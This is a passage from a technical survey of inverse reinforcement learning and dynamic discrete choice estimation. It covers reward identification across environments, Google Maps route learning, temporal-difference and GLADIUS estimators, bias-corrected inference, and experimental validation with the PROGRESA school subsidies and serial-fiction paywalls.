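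The same paper proves that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the manager does. His choices never reveal a dislike of rain, because the dislike applies equally to every action and he cannot change the weather. This does not affect predictions of his behaviour while the weather stays beyond his control, but it would matter to anyone using the reward to measure his welfare.

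The rank test assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading this assumption can be, using an example with one good state, one bad state and two actions. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, taking one of the actions in the bad state slightly raises the probability of staying there. The two environments pass the rank test however small this effect is.

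Suppose the increase is one percentage point and $\beta=0.9$. The expert then takes the harmful action 49.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite reward, which favors the bad state, would take it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need roughly 50,000 choices in that state before the difference reached two standard errors. But in a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to leave the good state, it would stay 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the opposite reward.

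Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how similar two environments are in the reward changes that can't be detected from the expert's behavior. If two environments differ enough by this measure, a reward that nearly explains the expert's behavior in both will work nearly as well under any transition probabilities. With a single environment, they can guarantee this only for small changes to that environment.

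### Choosing where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. It first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should add the most information about the reward. They prove that after the first pass, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Other environments can have an additional error from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

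They tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives 100 times its worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments. In one set of ten training environments, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount. The other set included some near-duplicates and some unusual environments.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
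|---|---|---|
| Choose environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choose environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's choices in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Use GAIL's classifier from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments differed evenly, nearly all of the improvement came from using several of them rather than from choosing among them. The choice mattered more when they differed unevenly. The version without a warm-up, which the proof doesn't cover, gave the best results.

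In both columns, a reward inferred in one environment did worse than a copy of the expert's choices. These results suggest that a reward is not more portable than a policy when the reward's shaping has not been determined, though people often justify inverse reinforcement learning by that portability.

The guarantees and tests cover only small environments with finitely many states and rewards that are linear in known features, so they do not yet extend to a robot like the ant. In another test, with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. Villin and colleagues found that the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders evenly around such a maze, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

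## Routes in Google Maps: estimation with very large state spaces

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) extended the approach of the Pittsburgh taxi study to roads around the world. Their model has about 200 million states, nearly all of them road segments, and its largest reward function has 360 million parameters. They trained it on 110 million trips, while the Pittsburgh study used about 1,850.

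The trips came from people who used the app's navigation over two weeks, in cars or on two-wheelers such as mopeds. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS readings or unusual lengths, then trained on some dates and tested on others.

### How often the model picks the driver's route

For each test trip, the model proposed the route with the highest reward between the true origin and destination. Its accuracy is the share of trips for which this route matched the driver's exactly. The overlap score is more lenient: it divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear in either. Worldwide training was expensive, so the team first compared methods in nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. These are the results for cars:

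| Reward | Exact matches | Overlap | Average log probability of the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.34% | 65.66% | – |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.74% | 68.23% | – |
| Linear in road features | 45.52% | 69.65% | −3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% | −3.59 |
| One parameter for each connection between segments | 49.26% | 70.95% | −26.75 |
| Neural network plus one parameter for each connection | 50.30% | 70.86% | −2.88 |

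The worldwide model raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%. That is an increase of about seven percentage points, or the 16% relative gain that Barnes and colleagues report. The 24% gain is for two-wheelers and comes from the test cities, because the team had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. In both cases, "route quality" means agreement with the routes people took. Since the app was giving directions during these trips, some of that agreement may come from people following its earlier suggestions.

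Most of the improvement came from the richer reward. With the same reward, the standard maximum-entropy method got 50.07% of the car routes right, compared with 50.30% for the team's new algorithm. Barnes and colleagues call this difference significant, but their threshold was a p-value of 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05.

In the fifth row of the table, a reward with one parameter for each connection picked the right route far more often than the neural network did, yet gave the drivers' actual routes much lower probabilities on average. An app that recommends a single route needs only the best one, so it can use a reward even if that reward describes the spread of drivers' choices badly.

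### Planning on 200 million road segments

The standard algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every destination after each change in the reward. It starts with a value of zero at the destination and minus infinity everywhere else, and each iteration extends the finite values one segment further back. Reaching an origin 1,000 segments from the destination therefore takes at least 1,000 iterations.

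Barnes and colleagues start instead from the reward of the best single route to the destination, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. The log-sum over all routes is always at least this high, so the new starting point is closer to the solution. For the three roads of 4, 5 and 6 miles, with a weight of $-0.305$ per mile, the best route has a reward of $-1.22$ and the log-sum is $-0.40$. This starting point made training 16% faster in their tests.

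Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, also stops early. If $V_0(s)$ is the value of the best single route from segment $s$, it computes

$$V_h(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(r(s,a)+V_{h-1}(s')\big)$$

for $h=1,\dots,H$. The model driver chooses at random, using the resulting softmax probabilities, for the first $H$ segments and then follows the best route to the destination. With $H=1$, this is the model of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the driver plans to take the best action from the next step on. With unlimited $H$, it is the maximum-entropy model.

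A horizon of 10 gave the highest accuracy, and training was 70% faster than with the standard method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes for the next stretch and simplify beyond it, but the small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for that. A finite horizon has a clearer mathematical advantage because it rules out an infinite sum over routes, which caused large jumps in the standard method's training loss when rewards came close to zero.

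The team also simplified the map by merging segments that allow only one way onward and splitting junctions with many exits, so that the computer could store the network in a more compact table. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy. The team then divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on one graphics processor, spread over many machines.

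### A gate that drivers seem to like

Learning a reward is practical here because one reward serves every destination. A policy would need choice probabilities for each pair of current segment and destination, or about $4\times10^{16}$ pairs. With a reward, Google can store one number for each connection, precompute shortcuts through the network and run a fast graph search whenever someone asks for directions.

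Some of the stored numbers cancel errors in other parts of the reward and do not represent preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road segment as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Training gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment, which corrected the recommendation.

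Potential shaping creates a more general ambiguity. Adding $h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ changes the total reward of all routes for the same trip by the same amount, so even data on trips to every possible destination cannot identify $h$. Requiring rewards to be nonpositive restricts $h$ but does not determine it uniquely.

If a road closes, the remaining routes keep their ranking, so the ambiguity does no harm. Adding a road is riskier because the model has no trained parameter for it, and the reward suggested by its features may be inconsistent with the shaping in the rewards of neighbouring segments. Shaping also makes the difference between two segments' learned rewards a poor measure of how much drivers would pay to use one instead of the other.

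### When nobody can list the states

Two hundred million states are manageable on a road map because each segment has only a few exits and the outcome of each turn is certain. A bus engine model of similar size is harder to estimate because wear is random, so the economist also needs the probabilities of moving between states. Adding five measurements with 20 levels each to the 90 mileage bins would produce 288 million states, and Rust had only 8,156 monthly observations.

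Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality: with $N$ levels for each of $d$ variables, the number of states is $N^d$. A finer grid is not the only possible approach, but Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that limits every algorithm. In the worst case, the work needed to find $V$ to within an error $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\epsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_c},$$

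where $d_s$ and $d_c$ are the numbers of continuous state and choice variables. With five state variables and one choice variable, halving the error multiplies this bound by $2^{11}=2{,}048$. Problems with special structure can be easier. A short list of actions may help, although economists still disagree about how far random sampling can break the curse in such problems.

In practice, researchers replace the table of values with a formula that has fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of chosen functions or a neural network. They then look for parameters that make the values nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. They can also avoid modelling transitions by using the next state in each record in place of the average over all possible next states, as long as they do not square the error.

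### Why squaring the error goes wrong

For a record of state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, the sampled Bellman error is

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\beta V(s')-Q(s,a).$$

If $Q$ is correct, $\delta$ averages zero over the possible next states. Its square does not. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, and only $V(s')$ varies, so

$$E[\delta^2\,|\,s,a]=\big(E[\delta\,|\,s,a]\big)^2+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\,|\,s,a\big).$$

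In the two-state garage, if the manager keeps a new engine, it is equally likely to be new or worn next month. The correct values give sampled errors of $+0.53$ and $-0.53$, so the average squared error is 0.28 even though the Bellman equation holds exactly. Minimising the squared error therefore pulls the estimated values of the possible next states too close together.

To see how much damage this can do, suppose the analyst knows the manager's choice probabilities and the replacement cost of 2. The anchor-action formula then says that, in months when he replaces an engine,

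$$V(s)=-2-\log\pi(\text{replace}|s)+\beta V(s')$$

on average. Let half of these months begin with a new engine and half with a worn one. If the analyst picks the two values that minimise the average squared difference between the sides, a new engine appears to be worth 0.65 more than a worn one, when the true gap is 1.17. The extra monthly cost of running a worn engine comes out as 0.71 instead of 1. These figures assume unlimited records, so collecting more data would not help.

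Two independent next states for the same month would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. Researchers therefore call it the double-sampling problem. But Kang points out that historical records contain only one next state for each month. In the small garage, the analyst can average over many months that begin in the same state before squaring. With several continuous measurements, no state recurs exactly, so this averaging is impossible. Google's road model avoids the problem because its next states are certain.

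### Averaging the errors instead

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, estimate the inputs to Hotz and Miller's logit, the discounted feature totals $F_k(s,a)$ and future shocks $E(s,a)$, directly from the records. They approximate each of these as a weighted sum of chosen functions, $F_k(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\omega_k$, and choose the weights so that the sampled errors are uncorrelated with those functions:

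$$\sum\phi(s,a)\big[f_k(s,a)+\beta\,\phi(s',a')\cdot\omega_k-\phi(s,a)\cdot\omega_k\big]=0.$$

The sum runs over the records, and $a'$ is the action the agent took next. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which updates a value by comparing it with the reward plus the value one step later. The sum does not square the errors, so it has no variance term. In the garage example, making the errors average zero in each state gives the correct gap of 1.17.

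The equations are linear, and with 50 functions the computer solves 50 of them for each feature, however many states there are. With finitely many states and actions, and a separate function for each state-action pair, the method gives the same $F_k$ as Hotz and Miller's method with raw frequencies. Otherwise the result depends on how well the chosen functions can approximate the true totals. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the error is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times that of the best approximation these functions allow. This factor is 10 when $\beta=0.9$ and 10,000 when $\beta=0.9999$, the value Rust used.

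The second method is approximate value iteration. Each round holds the future values fixed at the previous round's estimates and fits a model to predict today's feature plus the discounted future value. The target's variance does not depend on the new prediction, so squaring the error no longer distorts the fit. The analyst can use any good prediction method, including neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees.

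Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds as a default, which means 19 updates. These reduce an initial error to at most 14% of its size when $\beta=0.9$, but when $\beta=0.9999$ the guaranteed reduction is only 0.2%. A good starting guess is therefore essential when agents are patient, and Adusumilli and Eckardt propose using the result of the linear method.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* describes this second method as unstable, because fitting values in rounds can diverge even with unlimited data. That warning applies less here than to reinforcement learning in general, because Adusumilli and Eckardt evaluate the policy that produced the data, whereas the best-known failures arise when an algorithm evaluates one policy with data from another. They also prove that the method converges if the values are smooth enough and the prediction method is accurate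 enough.

The first version of the paper, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), used Rust's bus problem for a preliminary test. The 2025 version instead simulates firms that decide whether to enter a market, with seven unknown parameters and five continuous state variables. The linear method's average squared error was about a tenth of that from Hotz and Miller's approach with the states sorted into bins. The linear method was also three times as fast as another method that works only for a narrower class of models, and its accuracy was about the same or better.

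In a second simulation, several firms competed. Standard methods must average over everything the rivals might do, which takes a lot of computation when there are many firms. Here the data already include the rivals' actions, so the analyst can use the observed next state instead. Second-, third- and fourth-order polynomials gave similar estimates.

The temporal-difference method skips the transition model, which can make its estimates less precise. Rawat and Rust note that full maximum likelihood does better when the analyst knows the correct form of the transition probabilities. This advantage shrinks as the transition model needs more parameters, and with enough of them the temporal-difference method does better.

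### Subtracting the variance

Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain keep the squared error and estimate the term that spoils it. Their GLADIUS estimator trains one neural network for $Q(s,a)$ and another, $g(s,a)$, to predict next month's value. The best prediction is the conditional mean, and its average squared error is exactly the unwanted variance. The average squared Bellman error is therefore

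$$E[\delta^2]-\beta^2\min_g E\big[(V(s')-g(s,a))^2\big].$$

The computer alternates between improving the prediction $g$ and adjusting $Q$ to give the observed choices high probability and to satisfy the Bellman equation for an anchor action. It then computes the rewards for the other actions as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta g(s,a)$, without a transition model.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* proves that training its neural networks will find the best parameters, a guarantee that neural networks usually lack. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the networks can represent the true $Q$ and the true expected future value. It relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope can be close to zero only where the objective is close to its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The remaining statistical error shrinks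 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many observations reduce it to a tenth.

The researchers tested GLADIUS on simulated data from the ordinary bus problem and from a version with a very large state space. It matched or outperformed the existing methods in both. They count a method as scalable if it can handle at least $20^{10}$ states (about 10 trillion), which NFXP and the original Hotz–Miller method cannot.

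Simulations can supply any number of replacements, but Zurcher replaced only 60 engines. If replacement is the anchor, the Bellman condition applies only to those 60 months, and the network must extrapolate to every other state. Using "keep" as the anchor would provide over 8,000 months, but it would require knowing the operating cost at every mileage, which Rust was trying to estimate.

### One step of planning, one step of fitting

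Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, give a fuller account of the single-loop method, which alternates one policy step with one reward step. They rewrite the discounted likelihood as

$$L(\theta)=E\Big[\sum_t\beta^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-E\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big],$$

where the first average is over the expert's records. A good reward is one under which the expert earns a lot compared with what the model thinks anyone could expect from the same starting states. The gradient compares the expert's records with records simulated from the current policy.

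The algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to come within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a point where the likelihood is flat. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth therefore takes up to a hundred times as many steps. If the reward is a neural network, the result may be only a local optimum. In simulated robot control, including tests that reused the reward in a new environment, the method did better than the alternatives it was compared with.

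This algorithm still needs a transition model, either known transition probabilities or a simulator that can supply new states on demand. A roboticist may have one, but an economist with old maintenance records does not. For historical data, Zeng and colleagues first estimate the transitions and then add a penalty where that estimate is uncertain.

### Confidence intervals from flexible learners

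Economists want to know how far an estimate might be from the truth. The usual confidence interval assumes that errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and are centred on zero. Flexible learners smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and this leaves a bias that often shrinks more slowly than that. An interval that ignores the bias can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

Van der Laan and colleagues correct the estimate by measuring how the learner's mistakes affect the quantity of interest. For a simple case, suppose the quantity is the log probability of replacing a worn engine, and the learner's estimate $\hat\pi$ is 0.30 when the truth is 0.384. The uncorrected answer, $\log0.30=-1.204$, is too low by 0.247. The correction adds the average over worn months of

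$$\frac{d}{\hat\pi}-1,$$

where $d$ is 1 if the manager replaced the engine and 0 if he did not. With plenty of data this average is $0.384/0.30-1=0.28$, and the corrected answer is too high by only 0.033. If the learner's estimate improves to 0.342, halving its error, the error after correction falls to 0.007. The correction removes the part of the error that is proportional to the learner's mistake and leaves a part that depends on its square.

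The learners' errors can therefore shrink more slowly than the final estimate's error. With 10,000 observations, a learner whose error shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$ has an error of about 0.063, but the square of this is about 0.004, which is below $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$. Any error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ is small enough, because its square shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

A quantity such as the long-run value of a maintenance rule also depends on the transitions. Its correction includes a weighted average of the sampled errors $\delta$. The weights are larger for situations that would be common under the rule but are rare in the records. Because the errors are not squared, the double-sampling problem does not arise. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples and that no other well-behaved estimator can be more precise under the same assumptions.

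Adusumilli and Eckardt use a similar correction for the parameters of a linear reward. They also describe cross-fitting, in which the analyst trains the learner on one half of the data and applies it to the other, so that its errors are not masked by checking it on observations it has memorised. Van der Laan and colleagues allow the reward to take any form.

The theory requires every action to have some minimum probability in every state, which is a serious restriction for the buses. If Zurcher would replace a brand-new engine once in 124,000 months, one such replacement would get a weight of about 124,000 in the correction. The intervals cover only sampling error, so if the anchor is wrong, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong reward.

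### The manager's beliefs are still in the model

Temporal-difference estimation and GLADIUS need no transition model because they take the next state from the records. Both methods therefore assume that the manager's beliefs match those records, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust emphasise that such methods make this assumption even though they don't use transition probabilities explicitly.

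Suppose the manager believes that a new engine has a 90% chance of being worn by next month, when the true figure is 50%. His buses run on flat routes, but he then replaces 28.5% of worn engines, the same rate as on the hilly routes. An analyst who knows the replacement cost but uses the observed wear rate would conclude that a worn engine costs 0.69 a month to run, when the true cost is 1. The estimated model would fit every choice probability perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the records.

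With an explicit transition model, the analyst could ask the manager how fast he thinks engines wear and use his answer instead of the observed rate. A method that works directly from the states observed in the following month has no obvious way to use that answer.

These methods also need an assumption to distinguish the reward from its shaped versions. GLADIUS uses an anchor action, Adusumilli and Eckardt assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and van der Laan and colleagues assume the average reward in each state is known.

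To predict behaviour in a changed environment, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* suggests attaching the estimated rewards to the old records and running a reinforcement learning algorithm on them. This can predict the response to a tax on replacements, because engines still wear as they did before. It cannot predict what happens when the buses move to hillier routes, because every month-to-month transition in the records comes from the old routes. Adusumilli and Eckardt accept that such a prediction needs a model of the new transitions, but point out that the analyst can still estimate the costs without modelling the old transitions.

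## School subsidies and serial fiction: predictions checked by experiment

Rust could not check his demand curve for engines because engine prices had hardly changed in Madison. PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, let economists make this kind of check. It began in 1997 and paid poor rural families to keep their children in school, but randomly selected villages did not receive the payments at first. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated a model of family decisions using only families who had not been paid. They used it to predict the effect of the payments, then compared the prediction with the outcome in villages that received them. The 2006 journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, uses the same design.

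### What the families could choose

The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income, and more than three-quarters of the money was for schooling. Children had to attend at least 85% of school days. The amount rose with the child's grade and was highest in grades 7 to 9, when many children leave school to work. The experiment covered 506 villages: 320 joined the programme and 186 were controls. Families in the programme villages began receiving cheques in autumn 1998.

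Todd and Wolpin used data on 1,362 landless households from the control villages and 1,949 from the treatment villages, but for the treatment villages they used only data from before the cheques arrived. In their model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and how each child aged 6 to 15 will spend the year. Children can go to school or stay at home, and from age 12 they can also work for pay. A couple who could have another baby and whose children are 8, 13 and 14 therefore has $2\times2\times3\times3=36$ options.

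Parents in the model value consumption, their children, the schooling their children have completed and the help of children who stay at home. They cannot save or borrow. A child who attends school may still fail the grade, and parents bear an extra cost if the nearest secondary school is far away. The model includes births partly because a permanent subsidy could change how many children people have, which a short experiment would miss.

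Todd and Wolpin attach shocks to pregnancy, to the value of having boys or girls at home, to the parents' income and to children's earnings. Rust's approach would instead give this couple 36 independent Gumbel shocks a year, one for each action. In Todd and Wolpin's model, if a grandmother falls ill and the family needs a daughter's help, every option that keeps the daughter at home becomes more attractive. This is close to the shocks to consequences that Frick and colleagues later proposed, and it avoids treating 36 overlapping plans as unrelated, but the log-sum formula no longer applies.

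Families also differ permanently in ways the economist does not observe, such as how much they value schooling. Rust's model did not allow for such differences between buses.

### Wages in place of subsidies

Schooling up to grade 9 was free everywhere, so past data could not show how families respond to its price. But a child at school cannot earn a wage, and wages varied. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that has one child and looks only one year ahead. Let $v+\varepsilon$ be the value of a year of schooling to the parents in pesos, where $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $\tau$. They send the child to school if this exceeds the wage $w$, which happens with probability

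$$\Pr(\text{school})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v-w}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of $b$ pesos changes $v-w$ to $v+b-w$, exactly as a wage cut of $b$ would.

Suppose 84% of children attend school in villages where the wage is 6,000 pesos a year, and 50% attend where it is 9,000. Then $v$ is 9,000 and $\tau$ is 3,000. A subsidy of 1,500 pesos should raise attendance from 50% to 69% in the high-wage villages and from 84% to 93% in the low-wage villages. Because wages are in pesos, they also determine the scale of the shocks, whereas Rust needed the garage's bills to determine it.

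In the full model, families also have a reason to look ahead, because payments rise with the grade. A child who passes grade 6 becomes eligible for a larger payment, so even a family that would receive little this year may keep the child in school.

Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, and they probably had the best offers. Todd and Wolpin estimate that the average offer was about a third of the average wage of children who worked. To infer the offers that families turned down, they need a variable that affects wages but not the taste for schooling. They use distance to the nearest city, which in their model affects earnings but does not enter the utility function. If families near cities also care more about education, the model will underestimate how strongly families respond to money.

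The method also assumes that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso of lost wages. Parents might treat a payment tied to schooling differently from a child's earnings, for example because the mother controls one and the father the other. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago's *Education Choices in Mexico* (2009) used data from villages with and without the programme. According to Todd and Wolpin, an earlier version of that paper's model let the two kinds of income have different effects. Estimating those effects separately requires the data that Todd and Wolpin had kept for their test, so the same data can't then be used to test the model.

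### How demanding the test was

In the experiment, enrolment rose mainly among children aged 12 to 15, by similar amounts for girls and boys. Todd and Wolpin report that their predictions "track the experimental results closely". The results for children aged 7 to 11 are a weak test of the model, because nearly all these children already attended school and any model that matched this fact would predict almost no effect.

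Predictions for older children had much more room for error because, without the programme, attendance fell from about 90% at age 12 to 48% for boys and 40% for girls at age 15. However, the experiment measured the effects on this sample imprecisely. If ages were evenly spread and two-thirds of the children came from eligible families, it compared about 380 boys aged 12 to 15 in the treatment villages with 280 in the control villages. The difference in attendance between two such groups has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, even before allowing for similarities among children in the same village. A prediction for boys alone could therefore be wrong by several points without the experiment revealing the error.

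Economists often revise a model until it fits the data, and Todd and Wolpin chose the form of their utility function partly in this way. A good fit to the same data is then weak evidence for the model. Keeping the treatment results out of the estimation guards against this problem, but only partly in this case. Todd had co-written an earlier analysis of the experiment, so she and Wolpin knew roughly what the model would have to predict.

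Control families might also have expected to join the programme later and kept their children in school for that reason. Any such effect should have appeared in 1998 and not in 1997, before the programme began, but the model fitted both years about equally well.

Todd and Wolpin summarise earlier tests of this kind, which had mixed results. In 1992, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise predicted how workers at one firm would respond to a new bonus for retiring. Their dynamic model was more accurate than a standard statistical one. In 1997, Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's occupations at later ages. Their dynamic model was more accurate than a statistical one for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs. A version with myopic workers gave forecasts that were not credible.

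Todd and Wolpin then used their model to compare programmes that nobody had tried. They simulated half and double payments, payments for higher grades only, a bonus for finishing grade 9, and income support without a school requirement. They found a payment schedule that would increase schooling more than the actual one at a similar cost.

The one-year example shows why the division of money between grades matters. Raising attendance from 50% to 69% takes about 3.6 subsidies for each additional pupil, because most of the money goes to families who would have sent their children anyway. Where attendance is already 97%, the same subsidy raises it only to 99%, which takes about 46 subsidies per additional pupil. The experiment tested the model only at the actual payments, so only the model supports the predictions for other schedules.

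### Reading on, waiting or leaving

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studies a platform that publishes novels in short episodes. A reader who finishes an episode can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or give up on the story. The decision depends on what has happened in the plot and what the reader expects next, so the state has to include the text. The paper applies adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to 15 months of reading and payment records, using neural networks that take a numerical representation of each episode as input.

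Rewards in this model depend on the action, so the method needs an anchor. As Rawat and Rust explain, Lee and colleagues assume that leaving a story earns zero and leads to a final state worth zero. With $\sigma=1$, the choice value of leaving is then zero at every episode, and the log of the softmax rule gives

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(\text{leave}|s).$$

The fewer readers leave at an episode, the more the rest of the story must be worth to them. If 10% leave at one episode and 2% at the next, its value rises from 2.30 to 3.91.

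Ignore waiting for the moment, so that the other 90% read on, and let $\beta=0.9$ per episode. The reward for reading the first episode is

$$\log0.9+2.30-0.9\times3.91=-1.32.$$

Readers don't enjoy the episode but read it to reach the better one after it. If 10% also left at the next episode, the reward for reading the first would be $+0.12$. The same departure rate can therefore come from a dull episode followed by a good one or a tolerable episode followed by another like it.

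The anchor is plausible for someone who loses interest and forgets the story, but less so at a cliffhanger, where leaving may be frustrating. If leaving there really earns $-0.5$, the analyst overestimates the value of that point in the story by 0.5, and so underestimates the reward for the episode before it.

Readers also differ. Those who remain after 50 episodes are mostly fans, so a model with a single reward could wrongly imply that the story had improved. Lee and colleagues found two main groups, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", which accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. econirl's *AIRL-Het* documents how a software version of the method sorts readers. The program calculates how well each group's choice probabilities explain a reader's history, uses the results to weight that reader's data when it re-estimates each group's reward, and repeats.

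According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment in which a model estimated on the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Rawat and Rust don't say how large the errors were, so this result is harder to judge than the Mexican one.

### Where to put the paywall

Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to compare pricing policies. They found that free access can increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay, because it helps them get through weaker episodes. They recommend charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

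Suppose the platform in the two-episode example charges for one episode, and the price reduces the reward for reading it by 1.

| Where the platform charges | Leave at the weak episode | Leave at the strong episode | Share of readers who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 2% | – |
| Weak episode | 23% | 2% | 77% |
| Strong episode, as a surprise | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Strong episode, with warning | 21% | 5% | 75% |

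Charging for the strong episode works better when readers don't see it coming. If they expect the charge, many give up during the weak episode because the strong one after it costs more. The model of Lee and colleagues is much richer, with two kinds of reader and the option of waiting, so this example doesn't contradict their result. But it shows that the best place for a paywall can depend on what readers expect.

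A study by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, also in *Selected Abstracts*, used a natural experiment in which a platform based in the United States, apparently a different one, shortened its waiting times for 10,000 series. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce it because readers no longer needed to pay. Strong cliffhangers limited this loss. Shorter waits also attracted new readers, an effect that a model of whether existing readers continue cannot predict.

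An accurate prediction of how much people read does not show that reading makes them better off. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Renjie Bao's study of an American platform for short dramas with one-minute episodes. Bao used viewers' choices among prepaid bundles to infer how much they planned to watch, and found that paying viewers watched 82.1% more than planned. In Bao's simulations, breaks and default limits made viewers better off in the long run. A model that treats every decision to continue as evidence of utility would count those limits as a loss.

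### What a correct prediction leaves open

A prediction depends on a reward and on assumptions about shocks, discounting and beliefs, so its success supports them only jointly. Errors in different parts of a model can also cancel, as they probably did in McFadden's forecast for BART. Models with different rewards or assumptions may make the same prediction. For example, a model in which parents are myopic could also use wages to forecast the first year's response to a subsidy, so the Mexican result alone is not strong evidence that parents plan ahead.

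The kind of change an experiment makes also matters. In the two-state garage, a randomised tax on replacements would have confirmed all five of the rewards that fitted the manager's choices, including the one that gave badly wrong predictions for the hilly routes. A school subsidy resembles the tax because it adds a known sum to the reward for attending and does not change how attendance leads to higher grades. If utility is linear in money, every shaped version of the parents' reward gives the same prediction. Todd and Wolpin's choice of utility function rules out most of those versions, but the experiment could not test that choice.

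An experiment that made grades harder to pass would be a harder test, because it would change the transition probabilities. Simulations in the econirl documentation, using readers whose true rewards are known, provide some support for this. By the documentation's measure, acting on the estimated reward lost at most 0.015 in value after a change in rewards and 0.119 after a change in transitions.

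### Strange tastes or mistaken beliefs

The most serious objection is that people may act on false beliefs, which the analyst then mistakes for tastes. Readers cannot know how good the next episode is until they read it. In the example, 10% left at the weak episode, and the analyst inferred a reward of $-1.32$ by assuming that readers knew a better one was coming. If they expected no improvement, the reward was $+0.12$, so the episode was not a chore.

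*Modeling Story Expectations to Understand Engagement* (2024) points out that most empirical work extracts features from the content instead of modelling what the audience expects. *Learning When Reading* models the beliefs of readers who buy a book chapter by chapter and gradually learn how good it is from their own reading and other people's comments. Someone who keeps buying may therefore still be finding out whether they like the book.

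A successful experiment may do little to expose such a mistake. In the earlier example, the manager overestimates how fast new engines wear out, and the analyst fits the manager's choices perfectly with a running cost that is too low. The table shows how often the manager replaces worn engines and what the analyst would predict after each of two changes.

| | What the manager does | What the analyst predicts |
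|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A tax of 0.5 on each replacement | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| The manager learns the true wear rate | 38.4% | 28.5% |

An experiment would need about 14,000 observations of worn engines before the prediction error under the tax reached two standard errors, so most experiments would count that prediction as a success. Telling the manager the truth would raise his replacement rate by ten percentage points, but the analyst would predict no change because the model assumes he already knows it.

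In Todd and Wolpin's model, Mexican parents value their children's schooling directly, but part of that value may reflect a possibly mistaken belief about how much education raises earnings. The model could predict the subsidy's effect without separating tastes from beliefs because the subsidy changed neither. It could not predict the effect of a campaign that told parents what secondary school graduates earn.

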